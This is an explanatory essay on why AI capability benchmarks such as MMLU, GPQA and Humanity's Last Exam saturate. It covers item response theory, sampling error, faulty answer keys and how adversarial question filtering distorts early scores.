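# Benchmark Saturation and the Shifting Frame: Why AI Capability Tests Stop Being Informative, and What Their Trends Show About Economic Work

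## What a benchmark is and what it means for one to saturate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and companies and governments rely on them to decide what to deploy or regulate. Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time. A new test is usually hard for the best models at first, but their scores rise until they are all so high that the test no longer separates the models. Researchers call this saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 widely used text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them.

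### The parts of a benchmark

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark published in 2020, includes this high-school mathematics question: how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100? The choices are 75, 76, 22 and 23. The correct answer is 76, but someone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count both ends would choose 75.

The question is the task, which evaluators also call an item. The materials are whatever else the model receives. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (MMLU; Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) supplied a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, then up to five solved examples. Other benchmarks include spreadsheets or a whole codebase. The harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. MMLU needs almost no harness, because a program only has to send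 the text once and check which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability.

A grader then judges the response. For MMLU, the grader compares one letter with an answer key, but a grader can also be a suite of software tests, a second model with a marking scheme, or a human expert. The metric combines these judgments into one number. MMLU's metric is accuracy, the share of 14,079 test questions that the model gets right. When work has no single right answer, a common metric is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judge a model's work at least as good as a human expert's. GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of office work, uses this metric.

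The last element is the human baseline, the score that people get on the same tasks. MMLU has two. Crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%, not much above the 25% expected from blind guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated 89.8% for experts, using the 95th percentile of real exam-takers where they had the data and an educated guess where they did not. "Human level" on MMLU could therefore mean anything from about 35% to 90%.

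Small choices in these parts can change a score substantially. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks involved randomness that nobody could reproduce exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic gives only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

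A frame is everything a test's designer fixes before the model begins: the task, its wording, the materials, the tools, the stopping point and the standard of success. The writer Dan Shipper argued in May 2026 that a benchmark measures work only inside a frame.

### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU itself replaced earlier benchmarks. Top models had beaten the human score on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, within a year, and had roughly matched it on the harder SuperGLUE about a year after its 2019 release. Hendrycks and colleagues responded with a broader test, for which students gathered 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, out of practice exams and other free online sources. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 43.9%, while the smaller versions did no better than chance. Hendrycks and colleagues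 thought their test "likely to be an enduring and informative goalpost" and doubted that building bigger models would be enough to solve it.

Progress on MMLU was also faster than forecasters expected. In September 2021, participants on the prediction platform Hypermind expected a best score of 57.1% by June 2022. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that Google DeepMind's Gopher had reached 60% by December 2021. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that its successor, Chinchilla, scored 67.6% three months later, above the forecast for June 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, now lists MMLU among the tests on which the best models meet or exceed human performance.

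A revised version, MMLU-Pro, appeared in 2024 with ten answer options per question instead of four. For a time, it widened the gaps between models' scores. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one point apart on the original and nine points apart on the new version. By early 2026, the scores of the top 15 models had converged again, to within just over four points of each other.

GPQA, from 2023, was made difficult in another way. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not give the answer away. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the launch results. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, despite spending over half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject got 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later judged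 to be flawed. GPT-4 got 39%. Most later results are for GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions with the clearest split between experts and non-experts.

The two best-known successors date from 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a broad academic test built with adversarial filtering, which keeps only the candidate questions that chosen existing models get wrong. GDPval instead tests the kind of work people are paid to do. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from under 10% to 38.3% in one year, according to Stanford HAI.

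### Four events that are easy to confuse

People who call a benchmark "solved" or "saturated" may mean any of several things, none of which guarantees the others: a model has matched the human baseline, a model has reached the highest score the test allows, the test can no longer rank the best models, or models have mastered the skill the test was supposed to measure.

Matching the human baseline often happens first and is the result that makes the news. Stanford HAI puts the expert baseline on GPQA Diamond at 81.2%, and OpenAI's o3 passed it in late 2024 with 87.7%. In *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results table from the testing company Vals AI, GPT-5 has 85.6%, GPT-5.2 has 91.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 95.5%. All three beat the experts, but the test still distinguishes between them, with about ten points between the lowest and highest scores. Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out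 of their definition of saturation partly for this reason, and partly because human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured.

The ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could get, which is below 100% when some answer keys are wrong or graders disagree. If five keys in a hundred are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model that scores 98% must have reproduced some of the key's errors. The ceiling is unknown until someone checks the questions. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine benchmarks that found invalid-question rates from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The 42% may not apply to all of GSM8K, because the accompanying chart plots precision over 50 questions, which suggests that these were questions already suspected of being invalid rather than a sample of the whole test.

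A test can stop being useful for ranking models whether or not anyone knows the highest achievable score. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's top three models on GPQA Diamond scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, and the top 17 were within about three points of each other. The test has 198 questions, so the gap between first and second place is half a question. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, put the standard error of GPT-5's score on GPQA (roughly, the typical size of the error due to chance) at 2.2 points. A ranking based on quarter-point gaps is therefore mostly noise. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

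Official definitions of saturation pick out different events from this list. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, calls a test saturated when it no longer usefully differentiates between high-scoring models. Anthropic calls a test saturated when an AI agent has passed every task that can be solved. Akhtar and colleagues offer the most useful terms. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to its attainable maximum and can no longer be told apart reliably. They call it stagnant when the top models cannot be told apart but still score well below that maximum. A stagnant test may begin to separate models again when a new kind of model arrives.

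In practice, saturation is hard to distinguish from stagnation. The index that rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as saturated compares the spread of the top five scores with the expected noise, and it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. If the top five models were all stuck at 40%, the index would rate the benchmark as highly saturated, so some of the 29 may only be stagnant.

People usually care whether a model has mastered the underlying skill, and a benchmark score alone cannot establish that. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. The two can differ for several reasons.

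One is contamination, which occurs when test questions, answers or close variants appear in a model's training data or in what it can look up during the test. Another is training on the test task, which means preparing a model on the same kind of material as the test without using the test items themselves. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimize for it, underlies both.

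*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports contamination in 13.8% of MMLU questions. Changing the surface wording lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law. A drop of this size is enough to undo a claim that a model has just overtaken human experts, but it doesn't suggest that the models had merely memorised the test, since most of the score survived the rewording.

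External validity is the degree to which a test result predicts performance outside the test. Even real mastery of every question of a given kind does not guarantee it. A model that answers every bar-exam question correctly may still be unable to run a case. A test can also understate what a model can do. On CORE-Bench, a model that could do most of the work scored 42% because of faults in the test.

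Saturation isn't bad in itself. If a test measures the skill it was meant to measure, scores at the ceiling show that models now have that skill, which is what the test's makers hoped for. Akhtar and colleagues therefore call saturation neutral, and see a problem only where models with similar scores differ in ways that a finer test would reveal. A saturated test can also still be useful. Anthropic moves tests that its agents pass almost every time into a regression suite, which engineers rerun after each change. They don't expect to learn anything from a score near 100%, but a sudden drop means that something has broken.

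New tests that the best models fail can still be easy to write, which suggests that high scores don't generally mean broad mastery. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) describes one such test. At a staff retreat, the group bought a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, gave AI systems the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. Top models scored about 40%, when the best of them were scoring above 90% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI had no careful human baseline, but its rough trials suggest that people can do the task in well under half an hour.

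Part of the explanation is that the manual tests vision and GPQA tests text. But the same thing had already happened with text alone, when models that did well on SuperGLUE did badly on MMLU. The pattern is also older than language models. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) recalls that chess was treated as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it counted for much less. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss an ability as mere mechanism once a machine has it. That may explain some of the changes in the standards for intelligence, but it cannot explain the 40%, which is a real failure at a task that people find manageable. Scores on each test rise fast, but someone can soon make another test on which the same models do badly.

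## The statistics of a test that is too easy or too hard

A test can compare models only if their abilities lie somewhere near the difficulty of its questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor, GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. The company's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, although o3 is stronger.

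### How much one question reveals

Exam boards have dealt with this problem for decades using item response theory, which predicts each answer from the ability of the test-taker and the properties of the question. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply a standard version of it to language models:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here p is the chance that a model answers an item correctly, C is the model's ability, D is the item's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and one three units above it has a 95% chance. A larger a makes the chance rise more steeply as ability passes difficulty.

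The same formula gives the amount that one answer reveals about C, which statisticians call Fisher information. A small increase in ability changes p at a rate of a·p(1−p). The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is p(1−p). Information is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

information = (a·p(1−p))² / (p(1−p)) = a²p(1−p)

The information a question provides, a²p(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25a². At p = 0.95 it is 0.0475a², about a fifth of the maximum, and at p = 0.99 it is about a twenty-fifth. Information adds up across questions, so it takes about 526 questions that a model gets right 95% of the time to measure its ability as precisely as 100 questions that it gets right half the time. The formula is symmetric, so questions with a 5% success rate are as uninformative as those with a 95% success rate. Steepness, a, matters even more than the success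 rate. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that doubling a quadruples the information.

Many questions in real benchmarks provide very little information about a model's ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted this kind of curve to several safety tests. On three of them (AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio), the vast majority of items provided little information about a model of median ability, and a few items with steep curves provided most of it. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that the estimated information of many items falls almost to zero, especially for the weakest and strongest models. Part of this drop occurs only because the calculation treats each item's difficulty as exactly known, and that part largely disappears when the calculation allows for uncertainty about difficulty.

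A new test that looks hard on average can have the same problem. One public dataset records the answers of 19 AI systems to 1,792 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. Its sample questions include some that no system solved, one that 44% solved, one that 78% solved and one that every system solved. The questions that no system or every system solved don't help rank those systems. But the dataset covers only 39% of the possible pairs of system and question, so some of these rates may be based on very few attempts.

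Choosing questions to suit each model recovers some of the lost information. Hofmann and colleagues followed a small model, OLMo2-7B, through its training using HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Over the last 30% of training, its accuracy on 500 randomly chosen questions fluctuated around the same level. When they instead picked the 500 most informative questions for the model at each stage, and estimated its ability rather than reporting its accuracy, the estimate kept rising to the end. Some apparent saturation therefore comes from averaging a few useful questions with many useless ones. But the method needs a supply of questions at the right difficulty. It also cannot rank questions that no model has yet solved, because it assigns them all the same maximum difficulty.

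The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. As *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains, this means a model with higher ability must have a higher predicted chance of success on every item. Real models are more uneven. Ho and colleagues applied the same curve to whole benchmarks and found that some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Two models can therefore differ on particular kinds of question even when a test is too easy to separate them overall.

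### Why steady progress can look like a leap and then a stall

Suppose that the ability of the best model rises by exactly one unit every quarter, and that a benchmark's overall score follows the curve above with a steepness of 1. If the first model is four units below the benchmark's difficulty, the scores are:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
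| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Ability grows at the same speed throughout, but the score doesn't. It rises by 61 points between the third and sixth quarters, which would look like a breakthrough, and by 3 between the eighth and ninth, which would look like a plateau.

Some evidence suggests that progress has been fairly steady. Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which put all of them on one scale. The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The growth was close to linear, even though the fit did not use the models' release dates.

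At that rate, scores on a benchmark take about 8/a years to rise from 10% to 90%. That is eight years at a steepness of 1, the value that Ho and colleagues assign to WinoGrande by convention, and one year at a steepness of 8. For a whole benchmark, steepness depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the test separates models of similar ability very well, but only for a short time. A wide spread of difficulty makes the test last longer but leaves fewer useful questions for any particular model.

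The assumed curve also defines the units of ability, so a different curve could make the straight line bend. One reason to take the line seriously is that the ability estimates closely track the logarithm of another measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. A steady rise on the ability scale therefore corresponds to exponential growth in task length.

Because of the S-shape, a jump in the score of one benchmark is only weak evidence of a jump in ability, though real jumps remain possible. The flat part at the bottom of the curve also makes forecasting harder, because when every model scores near zero, it is hard to tell whether the test is slightly too hard or far too hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A score of 2% therefore gives little assurance that a test will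 stay informative for long.

### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation, and for n independent questions marked right or wrong it is:

standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

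If a model scores 85% on the 220 tasks in GDPval's public set, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 220), or about 2.4 points. If a model scores 60% on the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 2,500), or about 1 point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 80% to 90% for the first score and from about 58% to 62% for the second.

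Comparing two models adds the uncertainty of the second score. If the models answered separate samples of questions, the error of the difference would be about 1.4 times as large as the error of one score. But models usually answer the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard, so Miller recommends comparing them question by question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, did this for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks, the error of the paired difference is about the same as the error of a single score. By this rule of thumb, a lead must be about 4.7 points on the 220 tasks, or about 1.9 points on the 2,500 questions, to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

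Repeated runs can reduce the noise further, because some of it comes from a model giving different answers to the same question across runs. For models that score around 50% on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 points, a paired comparison about 8 points, and a paired comparison averaged over many runs 2 to 4 points. More runs do not reduce the noise from having chosen these 164 problems instead of others.

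Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the simple formula's error bars are adequate for tests with thousands of questions but too narrow for small ones. In the extreme case where a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero. With 220 tasks the problem is milder, but 2.4 points is probably still a little low.

Related questions make the standard error larger. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP was about three times the simple one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was nearly twice the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard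 errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that holds generally, the true standard errors are between 1.7 and 2.5 times the published ones.

Near the ceiling, the standard error can also give a false sense of precision. On 220 tasks, it is 3.4 points for a model that scores 50% but only 1.5 points for one that scores 95%. The test is still worse at comparing models near the ceiling, because the differences between scores shrink faster than the standard errors do. For example, a second model might be half a unit more able than the first, with a steepness of 1. If the first model scores 50%, the second should score 62%, a gap of more than three standard errors. If the first scores 95%, the second should score 97%, a gap of barely more than one standard error.

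### What wrong answer keys do to the ceiling

Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and that a model answers a share q of the questions correctly, whether or not their keys are right. On questions with a wrong key, it gets credit only when it makes the same mistake as the key, which happens at some rate r. Its score is then:

score = (1 − e)q + er

With q = 1 and r = 0, this gives a ceiling of 1 − e, where the S-shaped curve flattens out. Guessing raises the floor, so a four-option test with the wrong answer key for 5% of its questions has only 70 points between guessing every answer (25%) and knowing every answer (95%).

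Wrong answer keys have little effect on a ranking when scores are in the middle of the range. If 5% of the keys are wrong and no model matches them, every gap shrinks by 5%, so a difference of 10 points becomes 9.5. Near the top, wrong keys can reverse the order. If model A answers 99% of questions correctly and never matches a wrong key, it scores 94.1%. If model B answers 96% correctly but reproduces four out of five of the wrong keys, perhaps because it saw them in training, it scores 95.2% and ranks above A despite being the worse model.

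Errors in the answer key also make a plateau in scores hard to interpret. If scores stop at 93%, the models may have a remaining weakness, or 7% of the answers in the key may be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is known to have such errors. Coding tests can have an equivalent fault even without an answer key. OpenAI found, as cited by Akhtar and colleagues, that many of the tasks models often fail on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had checks that rejected working solutions.

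Item response theory can help find questions with wrong answer keys. Strong models are usually no more likely than weak ones to match a wrong answer, so the curve for such a question tends to be flat. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of the flattest items were mislabelled. When they selected MMLU questions by information, which favours steep items, they got about 75 times fewer mislabelled questions than with random selection. But a flat curve is only a reason to check a question, because ambiguous or irrelevant questions can produce one too.

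### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure saturation across the field, rating 29 of 60 benchmarks as saturated. They started with the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 technical documents that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests with clear scoring rules, up-to-date leaderboards and sustained use, then added others from the research literature to fill gaps. The final 60 were between 1 and 114 months old. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including how people had written the questions, whether the test data were public, and the scores of the top five models.

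Calculating their saturation index from the scores of the first and fifth models, s₁ and s₅, takes four steps:

1. Replace the number of questions n with an "effective" number, √n.
2. Calculate the standard error of the difference between the two scores, using the effective number: √(s₁(1−s₁)/√n + s₅(1−s₅)/√n).
3. Divide the difference between the scores by this error. Call the result R.
4. Calculate the index as exp(−R²).

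An index of 1 means that the top five models have identical scores, and a value near 0 means that their scores are far apart. Fifteen benchmarks had an index from 0.7 up to 0.9, which the study calls high saturation, and 14 had an index of 0.9 or more, which it calls very high.

Suppose a test has 2,500 questions, the best model scores 95%, and the fifth-best scores 93%. The effective number of questions is 50. The squared error is 0.95 × 0.05 / 50 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 50 = 0.00225, and its square root gives an error of 4.7 points. R is the 2-point gap between the scores divided by this error, or about 0.42. The index is then exp(−0.18), or about 0.84, which counts as highly saturated.

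With the real number of questions, the error falls to 0.67 points, the two-point gap is about three standard errors wide, and the index drops to about 0.0001, in the study's lowest category. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated merely because of their size. The problems with clustered questions and evaluation pipelines provide some justification for larger errors than the simple formula suggests. But correcting for those problems changed the error by a factor of about two or three, while the square root makes it seven times larger for a test of 2,500 questions.

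In the study's sensitivity check, using the true test sizes left the order of the benchmarks much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The comparison of which tests are more saturated is therefore fairly robust, but it would be a mistake to read the headline count of 29 as the number of tests that can no longer separate the leading models, because that count depends on the test sizes used.

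Some of the study's verdicts on individual benchmarks also conflict with its own error estimates. It says that the spread of scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, exceeds the uncertainty, but the spread is 6.7 points and the estimated error is 8.6. It also says that Humanity's Last Exam separates models strongly, citing an 11.4-point spread and an error of 9.3 points. That spread is only 1.23 times the error, and the study's rule requires a gap of more than 1.96 times the error before models count as different, so the index doesn't support the verdict. The verdict is probably right anyway, because with the real test size the error would be about 1.3 points and the models would be clearly distinct.

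Because the index measures only how tightly the top scores cluster, it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, gets an index of 0.99 with top scores of about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge looks more like stagnation than completion. The formula is even slightly biased toward rating mid-scale scores as more saturated than scores near the top, because sampling error is largest in the middle of the scale. On 2,500 questions, a gap between 52% and 50% gives an index of 0.96, while the same two-point gap between 95% and 93% gives 0.84. In a short summary of the study, Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a test whose stagnation later ended.

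The study also examines which benchmarks saturate, but its evidence on this is weaker. According to its abstract, saturation increases with age. The share of saturated benchmarks does rise, from 43% of those released in the previous two years to 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend isn't statistically significant. A regression that considers many properties together does find a consistent association with age, so the claim has some support. The sample may also understate the effect, because the study excluded tests with outdated leaderboards, which probably include tests that everyone abandoned after they saturated.

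In the same regression, larger tests are less saturated. Part of this association comes from the index's formula, which includes the number of questions. More questions do reduce sampling error, but the association is weak evidence that large tests stay hard for longer.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, and they write in their summary that private test sets have "no protective effect". But the sample contained 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones, so the study had little chance of detecting a benefit. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the result could still have been luck, because 4 benchmarks picked at random from a group in which 29 of 60 are saturated would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time.

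Akhtar and colleagues also say in their abstract that expert curation makes a benchmark more resistant to saturation. Expert-written tests in their sample were less saturated, but the crowdsourced tests were older on average. Multilingual tests also appeared more resistant than English-only ones, but they dismissed that advantage because the multilingual tests were 16 months younger on average. They report that expert-written tests were less saturated at comparable ages, which is a reason to take the claim about expert curation more seriously, and experts plausibly write harder questions. But in the body of the paper they say only that expert-driven design "may improve robustness to saturation", which is about as much as 60 benchmarks of such different ages can support.

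## How tasks are chosen: the case of Humanity's Last Exam

When Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8% on it. By October 2026, the best score was 61.4%. The exam was hard at first partly because its organizers kept only questions that leading models had got wrong. This way of choosing questions makes the early scores difficult to interpret, and it let in many questions with wrong answer keys.

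### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, organized Humanity's Last Exam. They wanted a broad academic test to follow MMLU, on which top models were scoring above 90%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026) describes how they built it. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

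Each contributor submitted a question, its answer and a worked solution. Before anyone reviewed the question, the submission system tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It also tested text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

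Reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed each question one to three times and helped its author improve it, which left about 6,000 candidates. The organizers and a group of expert reviewers made the final selection, and the first release of *Humanity's Last Exam* had 3,000 questions. Over the next ten weeks, the organizers offered rewards for reports of errors and removed questions whose answers were easy to find with a web search. The exam reached its final size of 2,500 questions on April 3, 2025. The organizers also keep a private set of questions. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its training has probably fitted it to the public ones.

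Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, and about 14% include an image. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone.

The four main models used to filter the questions all scored low on the finished exam: GPT-4o 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. There was no human score to compare them with. The organizers' claim that models were far behind experts rests on each question having an author who knew the answer, but probably no single person could answer more than a small part of the exam.

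### How filtering lowers the first scores

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions. A model has a 60% chance of getting each of 500 of them right, and no chance on the other 500, so its expected score on the whole set is 30%. The organizers try each question on the model once and keep only the ones it gets wrong. All 500 impossible questions remain, along with 200 of the others, because the model fails 40% of those by chance.

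The model scores 0% on these 700 questions because only questions it answered wrongly were kept. If it takes them again, it will get about 60% of the 200 right, which is 120 correct answers, or 17%. Statisticians call this kind of rise, which happens without any change in the model, regression to the mean.

More tries make the effect smaller. If a question must defeat several models, each with the same independent 60% chance on the easier half, few of those questions survive:

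| Failures required | Questions kept | Score of an unchanged model on a retest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 17.1% |
| 2 | 580 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 513 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 502 | 0.2% |

Adding a weak model to the filter helps much less. If the second model has only a 20% chance of correctly answering each question in the easier half, it removes 40 of the 200 lucky survivors, and the first model's retest score falls only from 17% to 15%. A filter of six models, some much weaker than the best one, may therefore do little more than a filter of two or three good ones.

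Rewriting also weakens the filter. If a model answers a question correctly, the contributor can change it slightly and try again. With up to three tries against one model, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time will pass 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), instead of 40%. In the example, 892 questions would then pass, and the unchanged model would score 26% on a retest, not far below its 30% on the unfiltered set.

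The organizers explain the scores above zero at launch in much the same way, saying that models answer inconsistently and sometimes get lucky. They decided against a stricter filter and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Some launch scores are even lower than guessing could produce. The multiple-choice questions have at least five options, so a model that guessed on all of them and failed everything else could score up to 4.8% on the exam. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, after the filter had removed many of the questions on which its first guess was right.

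Adversarial filtering can also distort comparisons between models. It selects questions partly for the chance failures and particular weaknesses of the models in the filter, which puts them at a disadvantage against models that were not in it. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not in the filter, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, according to the 2025 preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam*. Some of its lead over o1, which was in the filter, may come from this disadvantage.

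None of this can explain most of the later rise from 8% to 61%. Regression to the mean can account for o1's 8%, but it happens on the first retest and does not keep growing.

It does mean that an early score is a poor measure of how much of a subject a model knows. In the example, the same model scores 30% before filtering and 17% after it. For Humanity's Last Exam, about 19% of attempts produced a question that passed the filter. Many attempts were probably new versions of earlier questions, so the models may have answered fewer than 81% of the experts' original questions, but they did answer many that never reached the exam. When the *Nature* paper came out, a University of Sydney article, *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, explained that the questions were meant to be beyond current AI. The failure in its headline was therefore largely a result of how the questions were chosen.

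*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of questions from a mathematics workshop, used a looser filter, accepting a question if no more than three of five models got it right. Scores on such a test start higher, but some of its questions can separate existing models from the first day. The organizers also sent every question that no model had solved back to its author for another review, a sensible precaution because every model might have failed due to a wrong answer key.

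### Wrong answers and the ceiling

Adversarial filtering tends to raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have the wrong answer key. When a model answers one of those 50 correctly, the system marks it wrong, so nearly all 50 pass the filter. If 190 questions pass in total, about the same share as at Humanity's Last Exam, the error rate rises from 5% of the drafts to about 26% of the questions that pass.

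Expert review should catch some of these mistakes, but many questions were so specialized that the organizers did not expect reviewers to check every solution in full. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

In a July 2025 audit, FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI tools for science, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with human experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

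In reply, the exam's organizers reviewed a biology, chemistry and health subset themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question to which even one reviewer objected. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty. The organizers suggest that one objection may not be enough, because in several cases a reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed.

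They also point out that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, so the literature may not contain the answer. This is a fair defence of the contributors but a weaker one of the test, because if outside experts cannot confirm an answer, a model's wrong response may show only that it relied on the published evidence.

For the exam as a whole, the organizers recruited students from top US universities to solve two samples of 200 questions. After the first round, they corrected or removed similar faulty questions. The final estimate of expert disagreement was 15.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 20% for a sample of 200.

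The largest audit came from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and a final decision by their own specialists. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Many of the repairs corrected only the worked solution, which graders ignore, so the figure of 1,143 overstates how many errors affected scores.

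Comparing scores before and after the repairs gives a better estimate of the share of questions that were repaired. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.0 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 9.95 points on the whole text-only exam. If the repairs caused all of the rise, the repaired questions make up 9.95 / 38.0, or about 26%, of the text-only exam. The same calculation for the other six models gives between 24% and 29%. The gains reported in the study's text and table differ slightly for several models, but not enough to change this estimate much.

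Errors also occurred outside biology and chemistry. Among the questions that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues judged 37% of the mathematics answers to be wrong, almost the same share as in biology and medicine. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not determine whether most of the answers were correct.

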